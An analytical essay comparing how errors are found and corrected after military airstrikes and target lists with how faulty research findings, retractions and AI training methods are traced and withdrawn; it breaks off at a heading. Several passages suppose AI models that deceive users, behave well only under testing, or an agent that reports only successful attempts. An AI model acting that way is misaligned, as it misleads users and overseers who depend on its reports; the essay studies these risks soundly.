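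In *The Uncounted*, Khan and Gopal (2017) compared the official record of the American-led air war against the Islamic State in Iraq with what they found on the ground. After each strike, pilots and other officials watched the footage. If it showed signs of civilians, the coalition reviewed images and crew testimony and decided whether the report was credible. Most of the civilian deaths it acknowledged were identified this way. It rejected most allegations from outside, often because its logs showed no strike at that place and time. It did not routinely send investigators to the sites, citing access and security problems.

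Khan and Gopal visited all 103 sites that airstrikes had hit in three areas the Islamic State had held. They interviewed witnesses, dug for bomb fragments, compared satellite images from before and after, and mapped the houses where fighters had lived. They then gave the coordinates to Air Force analysts, who found a logged coalition strike within 50 metres of 30 sites. Six of those strikes had killed civilians, at least 21 people. Widening the radius to 600 metres gave 65 strikes, 15 of which had killed at least 54 civilians in total. Either way, about one strike in five had killed a civilian, compared with one in 157 in the coalition's own figures.

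This 31-fold difference calls for some caution because the official rate covers all of Iraq, while the three areas were a small town, a suburban area and a dense city neighbourhood, where any strike is more likely to hit civilians. On the other hand, the sample left out western Mosul, which may have suffered the most civilian deaths. With only 30 strikes in the sample, the true rate in such places could plausibly be anywhere from about 10% to 37%. Even 10% would be about fifteen times the official rate, so chance doesn't explain the gap.

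One of the strikes they investigated hit the Mosul home of Basim Razzo in September 2015. It killed his wife and daughter, and a second strike next door killed his brother and nephew. The coalition put a video of the attack online and described the houses as a car-bomb factory. In October 2015 an internal review found the report of civilian deaths credible, but the coalition left the deaths out of its public count. A spokesman later blamed the omission on "an administrative oversight". When the reporters asked about the strike a year afterwards, a press officer said the log for that date was empty. The coalition confirmed the strike in December 2016.

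In *War in Raqqa* (2019), Amnesty International and the monitoring group Airwars counted more than 1,600 civilians killed by the coalition's 2017 assault on the Syrian city. The coalition had admitted to 159. In August 2021 an American drone crew in Kabul followed an aid worker's car for hours and then destroyed it, killing him and nine of his relatives. The Pentagon defended the strike at first, but admitted the mistake nineteen days after the attack, once newspaper reporters had reconstructed the aid worker's day.

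Strikes are therefore observable to the people nearby, but much less so to the people who order them. In each case the neighbours knew within minutes, and enough evidence survived for strangers to work out months later what had happened. The armed forces could have found this out too, using existing methods, if they had sent someone to look. An autonomous drone would make the problem worse if its operators relied on its records, since it would record the tractor as a destroyed armoured vehicle.

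### How long errors in research survive

The time between a paper's publication and its retraction is one measure of how long a faulty finding can go uncorrected. *Why Has the Number of Scientific Retractions Increased?* (Steen, Casadevall and Fang, 2013) examined 2,047 retracted papers in PubMed, a database of biomedical research, and found an average of about 33 months. The average was about 50 months for papers published up to 2002 and about 24 months for later papers. Part of this drop appears only because the study ended in 2012, too early to include recent papers that journals would take ten years to retract. The figures also leave out faulty papers that nobody has caught.

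The time before a paper is withdrawn varies widely. Retraction Watch's *Weekend Reads* (2022) lists a mathematician who withdrew a preprint 24 years after submitting it. Computing's *Publisher withdraws study claiming ChatGPT boosts learning* describes the faster retraction of a May 2025 paper that other researchers had already cited hundreds of times.

Most errors never lead to a retraction. In *To Err Is Human*, Bianchi, Kwon and colleagues (2025) used GPT-5 to search 2,500 peer-reviewed papers from two leading AI conferences and one journal for objective mistakes, such as wrong formulas, miscalculations and tables that contradict the text. The system flagged an average of 4.66 mistakes per paper and at least one in 99.2% of papers. Most were minor, but 24% to 36% of papers, depending on the venue, had at least one that might change a result or mislead a reader. The average at the NeurIPS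 conference rose from 3.8 in 2021 to 5.9 in 2025.

When people reviewed 316 of the checker's flags, they confirmed 263, or 83%. When Bianchi and colleagues planted 90 errors in copies of their own papers, the checker found 60% of them. A rough correction for false flags and missed errors gives 4.66 × 0.83 / 0.60, or about 6.5 real mistakes per paper. This is only a guide, since the planted errors were in five papers and the reviewed flags came only from papers that seemed to contain a serious mistake.

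In one reported error, a 2018 paper gave the size of a dataset as 30 million pairs when it had about 0.3 million. Anyone who knew the dataset could have spotted this, but it was still there seven years later. Peer review is a weak filter even for large errors. *FLAWS* (2025) cites controlled studies in which expert reviewers missed major errors and recommended flawed papers for acceptance.

AI reviewers may shorten these delays considerably. Litvak (2026), in *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?*, planted 100 errors in ten psychology papers and gave them to several AI systems. The best found 71, the worst 30, and all of them together 93. Litvak did not count false alarms, which a laboratory would have to spend time on. In all seven errors that every system missed, he had deleted information from a paper. This is a problem for the research case, because an agent that tried forty changes and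 reported only the one that seemed to work could leave out the other attempts without writing a false sentence.

A laboratory can also look for patterns across many reports. Pal and Mueller (2026), in *AI Scientist Mission Control (AIMC)*, built a display for overseeing 103 papers written by an automated research system. It showed that papers with low review scores more often had weak comparisons, missing related work and too little statistical checking. An overseer could use this to learn which faults tend to recur in the system's work. But the scores and criticisms came from an automated reviewer, and Pal and Mueller state that their tool does not validate any scientific claim. Much like the officials who watched the strike footage without visiting the site, the overseer can review the output systematically but has not examined the experiments behind it.

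### Three corrections to measurements in use

Some findings are used as measuring instruments, so a fault in one affects every result that relied on it. Three organisations corrected well-known measures of AI ability in 2026.

METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, estimates the length of task that a model can complete half of the time, measured by how long a skilled person would need. It published a new version of these "time horizons" in January 2026. In March, in *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results*, it made a fix that lowered the figures for recent models by up to 20%. A figure of five hours might therefore drop to four. The fix does not change figures that people had already copied into forecasts.

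Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, maintains FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems. Epoch released the second version in June 2026 and describes it in *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)*. It addressed errors in 42% of all the problems, and the hardest tier shrank from 50 problems at its July 2025 launch to 43. Specialists had written the problems and a program could check the answers, which are close to the best conditions a benchmark can have.

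SWE-bench Verified tests whether an AI system can fix real bugs in open-source software, using automatic tests to check each fix. OpenAI released it in August 2024 after software developers had screened the problems for unfair tests. In February 2026, OpenAI published an audit of 138 problems that models often failed to solve. At least 59.4% of them had tests that rejected correct solutions. Leading models had also been trained on some of the problems. OpenAI concluded that the benchmark was no longer a useful measure of coding ability.

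The SWE-bench audit looked at problems that models failed, which is a natural way to find tests that are too strict. Tests that are too lenient produce passes, which people seldom check. The team head's agent got a perfect score, with no deceptive answers in its tests, so nobody has a reason to examine the tests for what they missed.

In all three cases the organisation that published the measure also published the correction, to its credit. Each correction therefore depended on someone who knew the measure from the inside, had the staff to re-examine it and was willing to admit the fault. When one team copies a test from another team's report, there may be nobody in that position.

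### The 722 mathematics manuscripts

Mathematics seems to show that errors in research can surface quickly. When a proof is written in Lean, a programming language for mathematics, a program checks every step. If a sign is wrong, the check fails as soon as someone runs it, before the error can spread, and the program shows the line where the reasoning breaks.

OpenAI used this method for ten results it announced in August 2026. According to Quartz (2026), the Lean files contained no instances of "sorry", the word that marks a step without a proof. In *A Human Audit of OpenAI's AI-Generated Mathematical Proofs*, Sienicki and Sienicki (2026) reviewed 18 assessments of the ten results and found that no confirmed serious error in a main result had survived scrutiny. One apparent error was a false alarm, caused by a bar over a symbol that disappeared when someone extracted the text from a PDF.

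By contrast, the collection that OpenAI released on 6 October contained 722 manuscripts, some of them 170 to 200 pages long, on 372 groups of problems, according to Xie's *What the Machine Invented* (2026). None had been peer reviewed, and some relied on other unverified manuscripts in the collection. Infobae's *OpenAI publica 700 trabajos matemáticos de IA entre errores y cuestionamientos* (2026) reports that about 42% of the main results had a Lean proof. Infobae's *Un error obliga a OpenAI a retirar tres estudios matemáticos* (2026) reports that the number theorist Kevin Buzzard looked at thirty manuscripts in his own field and told New Scientist that only one had been formally verified.

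OpenAI withdrew three of the manuscripts the next day. A sign error had invalidated an argument in one, and the other two used a construction that depended on it. OpenAI also revised fourteen more, repairing proofs, correcting statements and clarifying hypotheses. Accounts differ on who found the sign error. Infobae credits outside experts, while Fakti.bg's *OpenAI publishes 722 papers on 372 math problems* reports OpenAI's statement that an internal audit found the problems. Either way, people found the error and its consequences in about a day, which is very fast for a retraction. They could trace it to the other two manuscripts because a mathematical proof shows what it relies on.

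Errors have continued to turn up in OpenAI's mathematics. *Notes on Generative AI for Mathematical Research* (2026) reports that OSVerify, an AI system for refereeing proofs, found a nontrivial mistake in each of eleven OpenAI preprints. OpenAI's internal review had missed all of these mistakes. Experts confirmed them, and the preprints' main conclusions survived revision. At least one subject of the preprints, the Kakeya problem in four dimensions, also appears in the October collection. *Notes* also describes an AI-assisted proof by another mathematician in which OSVerify found a major error. An AI model repaired the proof and three other AI reviews found nothing wrong, but OSVerify then found a second error that invalidated it again.

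Most of the results have no Lean proof, so human readers have to find any errors. Infobae reports that Andrew Sutherland of MIT expects most of the results to be right or fixable but thinks some proofs contain errors, possibly serious ones. He also wants OpenAI to publish the thousands of problems its model failed to solve, which would show readers how many attempts lie behind the successes. Information Age's *Why OpenAI's latest results left mathematicians in shock* (2026) describes a senior mathematician who tried to read the solution to one of his favourite problems and found it unintelligible. Readers can't find mistakes in an argument they can't follow, and it may take them months to learn whether the text contains an argument at all.

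A Lean proof guarantees only what it states in Lean. *Navier-Stokes lost in translation* (2026) examines OpenAI's September proof about the equations of fluid flow, which came with a Lean version. The Lean code often assumes stronger bounds on functions than the corresponding results in the written paper do, so it does not show that the written proof is correct. The mismatch probably doesn't invalidate the result. According to Hindustan Times' *OpenAI’s approach to mathematics does not add up*, Anders Hansen of Cambridge, who led the study, thinks the Lean code does contain a valid solution, and OpenAI has suggested that its models may have produced two distinct proofs.

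Translation into Lean tends to expose weak points if the translators record them. *Long-horizon autoformalization of a core theorem underlying MIP\* = RE* (2026) describes a project to formalize a published result in quantum computing theory. The AI agents and reviewers had to file a note whenever they suspected a discrepancy between the original paper and the formal version, and could not simply weaken the Lean statement until it passed. Of the 25 notes they filed, some led to a corrected statement or a repaired proof, and in other cases the original paper's step turned out to be right.

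Errors in a research finding show up at once when a program can check the finding completely and someone has made sure the program is checking the right statement, so delay is not inherent to research findings. A program can't check "the method removes deception" in this way, because nobody knows how to write down in Lean what it would mean for a model to have stopped deceiving people.

### From a death to its cause

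Noticing a harm is only half of the task. Somebody also has to work back from it to the strike or the finding responsible. (Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven's tracing condition is a separate matter.)

Harm from a strike can be traced to its cause quite directly. The reporters Khan and Gopal visited a bombed house on the edge of the Iraqi town of Qaiyara, where an airstrike had killed a couple and three of their children. Several months later they found the local official who had called it in. While walking, he had seen an Islamic State mortar under some trees near the rail yard and passed on the coordinates. The fighters had moved the mortar by the time the coalition acted. Another informant may have reported a nearby house that the group had once occupied, so the cause is not fully settled.

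Beta-blockers, drugs that slow the heart, show how differently harm is traced when its cause is a research finding. In 1999 a Dutch team under Don Poldermans published the DECREASE I trial, which tested the drugs in 112 patients at high risk of heart trouble who were about to have blood vessel surgery. The team stopped the trial early because patients on the drug seemed to be surviving much better. *Quantity Over Quality* recounts how American health bodies then listed the treatment among their recommended safety practices and began to use it as a measure of hospital quality, and how Poldermans published further DECREASE trials, one of which extended the apparent benefit to patients at intermediate risk.

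In 2008 a much larger trial called POISE, with 8,351 patients, reported fewer heart attacks but more strokes and more deaths among those who received a beta-blocker. In 2011 Erasmus Medical Centre in Rotterdam dismissed Poldermans for breaches of research integrity, which he described as unintentional. In 2014 Bouri and colleagues published a meta-analysis in the journal *Heart* that excluded the DECREASE trials and pooled nine others, with 10,529 patients. Starting a beta-blocker before surgery raised the risk of death within 30 days by 27%.

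The evidence of harm came nine years after the first trial, and the pooled estimate about fifteen years after it. Surgeons could hardly have noticed the harm sooner from their own patients. Some people die after major surgery whatever drugs they take, and a surgeon who loses two patients in a hundred cannot tell that it should have been slightly fewer. Detecting the harm took a comparison between thousands of people who got the drug and thousands who did not.

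### The attributable fraction

The relative risk, or *RR*, is the risk of death with the drug divided by the risk without it. Here it is 1.27. The attributable fraction is the share of deaths among treated patients that are in excess of what would have happened without the drug:

attributable fraction = (RR − 1) / RR

With a relative risk of 1.27, about 21% of deaths among patients taking the drug are attributable to it (0.27/1.27). If 200 of every 10,000 patients would die without the drug and 254 die with it, the excess is 54 deaths, or about 21% of the 254.

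For a treated patient who died, 21% is a lower bound on the chance that the drug killed them. The calculation assumes that the drug killed 54 people and saved nobody, but beta-blockers also prevent some heart attacks. If the drug saved 50 of the 200 who would otherwise have died, it must have killed 104 others to bring the total to 254, and the share is then 104/254, or 41%. The trial's death counts would be the same in both cases, since they cannot show who would have lived under the other treatment. Sander Greenland and James Robins made a related point in *Conceptual Problems in the Definition and Interpretation of Attributable Fractions* (1988), which is that a drug may hasten a death that would have happened anyway, and so contribute to it without adding to the excess.

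The estimate of 1.27 has a 95% confidence interval of 1.01 to 1.60, so the attributable fraction could be anywhere from 1% to about 38%. The effect probably also varies between patients. *3rd Guideline for Perioperative Cardiovascular Evaluation of the Brazilian Society of Cardiology* cites a study of more than 780,000 patients in which beta-blockers were associated with lower mortality in high-risk patients, but with no benefit and possible harm in low-risk ones. The study did not assign treatments at random, so other differences between the patients may explain part of the pattern.

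The total can be large even when the share is uncertain. *Beta-blocker efficacy across different cardiovascular indications* reports one additional death for every 214 patients treated before non-cardiac surgery, and one heart attack prevented for every 72. About 100 million people have such surgery each year, according to *Quantity Over Quality*. If only one in a hundred of them had started a beta-blocker because of the DECREASE findings, there would be about 4,700 additional deaths a year, though nobody could identify which patients died for this reason.

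Courts face this problem when patients sue. In *Daubert v. Merrell Dow* (1995), a case about birth defects, a United States appeals court wanted evidence that the drug had more than doubled the risk, because a smaller increase would not make the drug the more likely cause of a particular injury. A relative risk of 2 gives an attributable fraction of 50%. At a relative risk of 1.27, every family relying on the statistics alone would lose, including those whose relatives the drug had killed.

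The same formula shows why it is much easier to trace a death to a bomb. A healthy adult's chance of dying on a given night might be one in 30,000. If a bomb hits the house, it might be one in two. The relative risk is then 15,000, and the attributable fraction is more than 99.99%. Basim Razzo knew that a bomb had killed his wife, though he spent more than a year trying to get the coalition to admit to its strike.

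### A fault in the next model

In the research case, suppose the company releases the next model and a hospital uses it to answer patients' questions. A patient asks whether two medicines are safe together. The model has the information that they are not, but it tells her they are, and she falls ill. The method was supposed to remove this kind of deception.

A person whose house has been bombed knows it, but a person whom a model has deceived usually doesn't, and the patient may take her illness for a side effect or bad luck. If a doctor suspects the model and the company hears of it, the investigators have many possible causes to consider. The method may never have worked outside the tests, or further training may have undone it, a possibility that Chen and colleagues did not test for their own methods. The fault may lie in the training data, in a setting that another team's agent copied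 from somewhere, or in the hospital's instructions to the model. Or the model may have given one of the few deceptive answers that even a good model gives.

The company would do better to start with a rate, as the heart researchers did. Suppose the old model deceived users in 100 of every 100,000 conversations and the new one does so in 127. The relative risk is again 1.27, and at least 21% of the new model's deceptive answers are due to something that changed. With the usual 5% threshold for significance and an 80% chance of finding the effect if it exists, the company would need about 245,000 conversations with each model to detect a difference of that size. A popular product has that many conversations in a day, but somebody still has to judge which of them were deceptive, and another AI system doing the judging may accept the same false answers.

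The old figure has to be comparable too. A company normally moves all its users to the new model at about the same time, and the questions people ask change from month to month. POISE had a placebo group because researchers had planned for one. The company could create a comparison group by leaving a random share of its users on the old model for some weeks, but it would have to decide this before the release.

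A model's fault is, in one respect, easier to trace than a death after surgery. The company can put the same question to two models as often as it likes, but nobody can operate on the same patient both with and without the drug. If the new model gives the dangerous answer about the medicines in 8 of 100 attempts and the old model in 2, the relative risk for that question is 4 and the attributable fraction is 75%, which would satisfy the American court.

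This shows that the new model is worse on that question, but not whether the team head's method made it worse. To find out, the company would have to train an otherwise identical model without her method. If the new model used 300 findings, testing each one this way would take 300 training runs. Some faults may appear only when two findings are used together, and there are 44,850 pairs. Training small models would cost much less, but a fault of the large model may not appear in them. Even two runs with the same recipe can produce somewhat different models, so a single comparison might mislead.

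Extra time before approval would not help with this problem, because the harm arises afterwards. The company would benefit from extra time after release, which would help with the rate, and with enough computing power it might eventually identify the method as a cause. But it could test only the findings it knew it had used, and a setting that nobody formally accepted might not be among them.

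## Stopping an engagement and withdrawing a finding

Even a prompt investigation cannot undo a death caused by a strike, so the weapons standard gives great weight to stopping an attack before it does harm. Withdrawing a false finding can still prevent harm years after publication, but only if the people who rely on the finding hear about the withdrawal and act on it.

### The time before impact

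Article 57 of Additional Protocol I requires an attack to be cancelled or suspended if it becomes apparent that the objective is not military, that it has special protection, as a hospital does, or that the civilian harm is likely to be excessive. The ICRC's study of customary law lists a similar duty as Rule 19. According to Reaching Critical Will's *CCW Report, Vol. 13, No. 3*, Austria cited both rules in the Geneva talks when it argued, against the United States, that a disputed new term was not far from existing law, which already links control to predictability.

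Measure D in the December 2025 text by the GGE on LAWS covers timely deactivation by people "and/or" self-deactivation by the weapon, so a weapon that nobody can deactivate would satisfy it as long as the weapon shuts itself down. Deactivation by people lets the officer act on something she has just learned, for instance that a bus has driven into the square. A mechanism she set beforehand to destroy the drone after ninety minutes would not protect the people on the bus at minute forty. Human Rights Watch does not list the measure among the cuts to the final version.

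The time the officer has depends on what she wants to stop. She can call off the whole attack at any point in the ninety minutes, and doing so after the first strike prevents the other two. Stopping a single strike is harder. A drone that flies at 40 metres a second and picks out a vehicle a kilometre away will reach it in 25 seconds. If the officer needs 15 seconds to notice a mistake, decide and send the command, she can stop the strike. If five drones make mistakes at the same moment, she needs 75 seconds to stop them all but still has 25, so she can stop only one.

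The duty to cancel also depends on somebody watching, because it arises when the problem "becomes apparent", and an officer who has turned off the video feed will not see it.

These rules assume that stopping an engagement becomes pointless after a certain moment. The officer's side can pay for a tractor or rebuild a bridge, but it can't reverse a death.

### What a retraction reaches

A finding has no such moment, so the company can withdraw the team head's method next week or in ten years. Withdrawal does not undo the harm already done. A patient who became ill because a model misled her into taking two dangerous medicines together is still ill afterwards. But a false finding keeps doing harm as long as people use it, so withdrawing it late is still worthwhile.

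Suppose a false finding injures 50 people a year and would stay in use for ten years. If the company withdraws it after two years and every user stops using it, the withdrawal prevents 400 of the 500 injuries. If only a tenth of users stop, it prevents 40. The value of a withdrawal depends heavily on how many users stop, and the best evidence on this comes from medicine.

In *Investigating the impact of trial retractions on the healthcare evidence ecosystem* (BMJ, 2025; also known as VITALITY Study I), Xu, Fan and colleagues examined 1,330 randomised trials on people from the Retraction Watch database. All had been retracted, meaning formally withdrawn after publication. The researchers searched 82,398 citations of these trials for systematic reviews (which gather the available studies on a question) that had pooled a retracted trial's numbers with others in a meta-analysis. They found 847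 such reviews, containing 4,095 meta-analyses.

Next they tried to reproduce each published result from the same data and methods, and succeeded for 3,902 meta-analyses. Then they removed the retracted trials and ran the same calculation on the remaining ones. The shares below take into account that many of the analyses have a trial or a review in common.

| Change after removing the retracted trials | Share of meta-analyses |
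|---|---|
| The effect changed direction | 8.4% |
| The result gained or lost statistical significance | 16.0% |
| Either of these | 20.6% |
| Both of these | 3.9% |
| The size of the effect changed by more than half | 15.7% |

In 205 of the 4,095 meta-analyses, every trial had been retracted. For example, a 2006 review of drugs for nausea after surgery pooled eight trials on whether droperidol makes patients dizzy, and all eight have been retracted. The review also pooled 19 trials and found that patients were 36% more likely to feel sick on droperidol than on granisetron. Only three of those trials remained after the retractions, and they showed no clear difference. A 2014 guideline that cited the review called the safety of anti-nausea drugs "well established".

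For 68 of the reviews, the change was large enough to alter a reader's conclusion, and 157 guideline documents drew on those reviews. Most of the guidelines came from academic associations and similar bodies, including the World Health Organization. Some of the 157 probably gave sound advice anyway, because a guideline can cite a review without using the result that changed, as happened with the comparison of droperidol and granisetron. But Xu and colleagues looked only for English-language guidelines and trials that had already been retracted. The editorial *Beyond retractions* argues that such trials are a small part of the flawed evidence in medicine.

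Xu and colleagues conclude that a retracted trial contaminates about three reviews on average, but that average covers only the 312 trials that reached a meta-analysis. Across all 1,330 trials, the average is about 0.64. About three-quarters of the retracted trials contaminated no meta-analysis that the researchers found, while a minority spread widely. Someone approving a finding can't easily tell in advance whether it will spread.

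Withdrawals affected larger bodies of evidence less. The odds that the effect changed direction were 2.6 times as high in a meta-analysis of 10 studies as in one of 20 or more. The team head's company may have only one or two findings about how to remove deception, so it could lose most of its evidence in a single withdrawal.

### Citations after a retraction

Of the 847 reviews, 324 appeared after at least one of their trials had been retracted, so their authors could have found this out by checking. Bakker, Boughton and Faggion (2024) note that review authors often cite retracted work unwittingly. The other 523 reviews came out before any retraction, so no check at the time of writing would have helped. CRESS, a French research centre for epidemiology, summarises a study of 50 reviews from leading general medical journals, in which 74% of the reviews had appeared before the studies they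 included were retracted. In such cases, someone has to correct a review that is already in use, and Xu and colleagues found that most of the reviews in their study had not been corrected.

An obvious remedy is to tell authors when a trial they cited has been retracted. Avenell, Bolland and colleagues tested this in a randomised trial, *Effect of Alerting Authors of Systematic Reviews and Guidelines*. They found 88 reviews and guidelines that had cited at least one of 27 retracted trials by one research group as evidence. Two researchers independently judged that the findings of 45 would probably change without the retracted trials, in most cases substantially. Two of the 88 had already been corrected. For the other 86, Avenell and colleagues sent up to three emails with the details. They chose at random whether to write to one author or several, and whether to include the journal's editor.

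Authors or editors replied for 44 of the 86 publications. Writing to three authors raised the reply rate from 40% to 62%, while including the editor made no clear difference. A year later, only nine publications had been corrected. Neither contacting more people nor the seriousness of the problem affected whether a publication was corrected.

This is strong evidence that notification alone doesn't work, although the emails went out in autumn 2020, when the pandemic was keeping many medical authors busy. The result concerns published corrections, and some doctors may have stopped relying on the trials for other reasons. Still, the authors had received a personal message naming the faulty trials. A colleague of the team head who copied the agent's test questions into another project would probably get no such message.

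### A method inside a trained model

Developers can't correct a trained model as easily as a doctor can change a prescription after hearing of a retraction. Training adjusts billions of numbers, called weights, in many small steps, and each step starts from the result of the one before. By the end, the effect of the team head's method is mixed in with everything else the model learned. If the company deletes the method from its shared code, future models will be trained without it, but the existing model won't change.

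Bodkin and colleagues warned that the reliable remedy is to train the model again. They do not measure how much training has to be repeated, which depends largely on when engineers first used the method. Suppose training takes 100 days and the company saves a copy of the model every evening. If engineers first used the method on day 95, they can return to the copy from day 94 and redo six days. If the method changed the first day's training data, they have to redo all 100.

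The company could instead keep the model and train it further to remove the fault, which would be much cheaper. But the company would use its tests to judge whether this had worked, and the worry in the research case is that the method taught the model to pass tests. Further training might do the same.

Computer scientists have looked for ways to remove something from a model without retraining all of it. *Machine Unlearning* (Bourtoule et al., 2021) proposes splitting the training data into parts, training a separate model on each part and combining the models' answers. To remove an item of data, a developer retrains only the model that learned from it. This works less well when the training method is flawed, because a company would normally use the same method on every part.

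A flaw can also spread from one model to another, because developers use existing models to write training data for new ones, as Chen and colleagues did in their early trial with Claude Sonnet 5. If the model that wrote the data had learned to behave well only in tests, the developer would have to examine every later model trained on that data, and perhaps the models trained on data that those models wrote.

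A company that runs a model on its own computers has an advantage over a medical journal because it can switch everyone to an older version the same afternoon, which is close to the officer's recall by radio. If it has released the weights, it can't take back other people's copies.

### Control after production

A strike takes effect practically as soon as it happens, so the officer has to judge it beforehand. After the agent reports a finding, it has no effect until someone relies on it. Before then, the company can repeat the experiments, ask another group to try the method with different tests, or decide not to use it. An army can rehearse a strike in simulation, but it can't see the results of the real strike before deciding whether to carry it out.

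Suppose, for illustration, that 30% of the methods the agent reports don't work. An independent group repeats each study with its own tests, wrongly confirming one in five of the bad methods and correctly confirming nine in ten of the good ones. The share of bad methods among those that pass is then 0.06/(0.06 + 0.63), or about 9%. If another group repeats the studies that passed, with the same error rates, the share falls to about 2%. The two rounds also reject about a fifth of the good methods, which may be acceptable when a method will shape the company's next model. The gain depends on the groups making different mistakes.

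Researchers can also check a finding after people have relied on it. Xu and colleagues recalculated thousands of meta-analyses without the retracted trials, in some cases many years after publication. They could do so because most reviews listed the trials they had pooled and the numbers from each. The 193 meta-analyses they could not reproduce exactly often had incomplete or inconsistent data. A laboratory that wants its own findings to be checkable later has to keep its experiments in a state that lets others rerun them.

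The officer can't lengthen the 25 seconds before impact, but the company decides how long to hold a method back. A rule could also set a minimum period. Bodkin and colleagues mention a 2026 proposal by Lifland and colleagues to make companies wait before using a new model for AI research. The delay is meant to slow AI development, but it would also give people time to find faults in the model.

Research has a structural advantage over lethal engagements because people have the opportunity to check a finding before they use it. The advantage is larger when the work is slow. A company in a hurry to train its next model gives up much of it, and also loses it when a finding spreads without anyone deciding to use it.

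### Rules for hazards that last

The 1980 convention under which the expert group on autonomous weapons met also covers hazards that remain after the fighting has moved on. Amended Protocol II, adopted in 1996, covers mines, booby-traps and similar devices. Protocol V, adopted in 2003, covers explosive remnants of war, which are munitions that failed to explode or that armed forces left behind. Neither protocol concerns research, so the comparison with findings is only an analogy. It is useful because a mine can injure someone years after the soldiers who laid it have gone home, and those soldiers never knew who would walk there.

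Unexploded shells are in one way more like false findings than mines are, because they result from a failure that nobody wanted, whereas a mine kills by working as its makers intended.

#### Recording

Under Amended Protocol II, armed forces must record where they lay mines, usually by reference to the coordinates of at least two fixed points. The records include the type and number of mines, the type of fuse and the date of laying. When active hostilities end, the parties must use this information to protect civilians and hand it over to the other side. Protocol V requires parties to record their use of explosive ordnance only as far as practicable.

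The counterpart for findings would be a register of every training run, test and decision that relied on a given finding. Unlike soldiers, who know where they put a mine, the team head doesn't know who has picked up her method, so its users would have to keep the register. Citations already provide a partial but crude record. Xu and colleagues had to sift tens of thousands of them to find fewer than a thousand reviews that had actually used the numbers.

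Amended Protocol II also requires anti-personnel mines to give off at least as strong a signal as eight grams of iron in a single piece, so that someone with an ordinary metal detector can find them when the map is lost. Similarly, some designers of AI tests put a unique string of characters in their files so that developers can search their training data for leaked copies. Searching for a string works for files, but it can't detect a method that an engineer has reimplemented from memory.

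#### Marking

Under Amended Protocol II, warning signs should be red or orange with a yellow reflecting border, and carry the word "mines" in a language that local people read. Forces have to place them around the edge of a minefield, where people will see them before they walk in.

A retraction notice is also a warning sign, but it is usually in the wrong place. It appears on the retracted trial, while a doctor reads the guideline that cites the review that pooled the trial. Avenell and colleagues recommend marking publications that cite retracted work until their authors have dealt with the problem, which would put the warning where the doctor can see it. Inside a company, software could go further. When someone withdraws a finding, it could automatically add a warning to every report, dataset and model that the register connects to the finding, and block training runs that use the withdrawn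 method. But signs and fences often failed to protect civilians from mines, and people may also ignore a warning that appears on too many reports.

#### Self-deactivation

The rules on self-deactivation come closest to measure D, and the ideas of self-destruction, self-neutralisation and self-deactivation appear in both texts. When forces scatter anti-personnel mines from aircraft or artillery, no more than 10% of the activated mines may fail to destroy themselves within 30 days. Each mine must also have a backup that deactivates it when a part such as a battery runs out, so that no more than one in a thousand still works after 120 days. If an army scatters 5,000 such mines, up to 500 may be left after 30 days, but no more than five may still work after 120 days.

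Findings don't expire on their own, as some mines do. The nearest counterpart is a rule that approvals lapse unless someone renews them, which a company can build into its own software by switching off any method whose approval has expired. An army loses little when an old mine goes dead, since it usually has no further use for it, but most of the findings that expire will be sound, and somebody has to spend time renewing them. It would make sense to set short approval periods for findings that have thin evidence and that many others depend on, and long ones for the rest.

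#### Clearance

After active hostilities end, Amended Protocol II requires the parties to clear their minefields without delay or maintain them with the required protections. Each party is responsible for the ground it controls. If it laid mines in an area it has since lost, it must offer technical and material help to whoever controls the area now. Protocol V has much the same rules for unexploded munitions. It also sets out an order of work, in which the party surveys the threat, sets priorities, and then marks and clears the affected places.

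Clearance after a withdrawn finding would mean checking everything that relied on it and recalculating, correcting or retraining where necessary. The division of labour in the protocols suits research quite well. The team head cannot retrain another company's model, and the other company may not know what was wrong with her method. Under a rule like Protocol V's, the other company would have to check its own model, while her company would supply the data, the code, an account of the fault and perhaps some of the money. Medicine seems to have no effective duty of either kind. Most authors did not correct their reviews even after Avenell and colleagues gave them the information.

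Prioritizing the work would also help. If forty of a company's models used the method, the company could start with those that give medical advice and leave the chatbot that answers questions about opening hours until last.

The protocols mostly tie clearance to the end of active hostilities. Research has no equivalent point, so the duty would have to begin when the finding is withdrawn. Clearance teams can also finish a field, because they know its edges and can search every square metre to a set depth, but a company can work through its whole register and still not know whether it has found every use of the finding.

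## Cases that do not fit the contrast

The contrast may not be simply between war and research, since armies also write reports and laboratories also do things that happen at a particular place and time. The officer relies on a claim from that morning's reconnaissance that there are no civilians in the square, and that claim may go wrong as a research finding does. The team head's company will have to start its next training run on a particular day in a particular building, and may be able to control the run as an army controls an attack.

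### Target lists

A target list contains claims that certain buildings or people are military. Commanders rely on these claims, sometimes years after an analyst wrote them down. A claim that was true at first can become false when soldiers move out and a family moves in.

The best-known AI systems for producing such lists are Israel's Gospel, which recommends buildings, and Lavender, which lists people. The Israeli military confirmed the Gospel on its website in November 2023, describing it as a tool that extracts intelligence quickly and recommends targets, which analysts then compare with their own identification. Aviv Kochavi, a former head of the military, said in 2023 that a machine had produced 100 targets in a day, whereas the military used to produce about 50 a year in Gaza.

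Less is established about Lavender. In April 2024, Yuval Abraham reported in +972 Magazine that the system had marked as many as 37,000 Palestinians as suspected militants early in the Gaza war. His sources were six anonymous Israeli intelligence officers, whose accounts The Guardian also published. They said the army had approved the system after manually checking several hundred names and finding about 90% correct, and that officers often spent about 20 seconds on each name, mostly to confirm the person was male.

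The military denied using AI to identify militants or predict who is one, and described Lavender as a database for cross-referencing intelligence. The Guardian then found a recording of a 2023 talk in which an officer from Israel's signals intelligence unit described using machine learning during the 2021 fighting to find unknown members of armed groups, starting from known ones. The recording makes the denial hard to accept in full, but the 37,000 names, the 90% and the 20 seconds still depend on the six officers' accounts.

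If the sources' figures are right, about 3,700 people were on the list by mistake, and one person could have reviewed all 37,000 names in about 206 hours. The mistakes were probably not independent. One source said the system's training data included employees of Gaza's Hamas-run Internal Security Ministry, whom he did not regard as militants. That choice could affect thousands of names, and an officer reviewing one name at a time can't see it.

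Intelligence assessments also build on one another. In October 2002, American intelligence agencies judged that Iraq had chemical and biological weapons, which it did not. The US Senate intelligence committee's 2004 report criticised "layering", in which analysts based new judgements on earlier ones without carrying the uncertainty forward. It also found that analysts shared the assumption that Iraq had an active weapons programme. The ten papers that rely on one theory about AI models go wrong in much the same way, although no AI system was involved in the Iraq assessments.

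### The school in Minab

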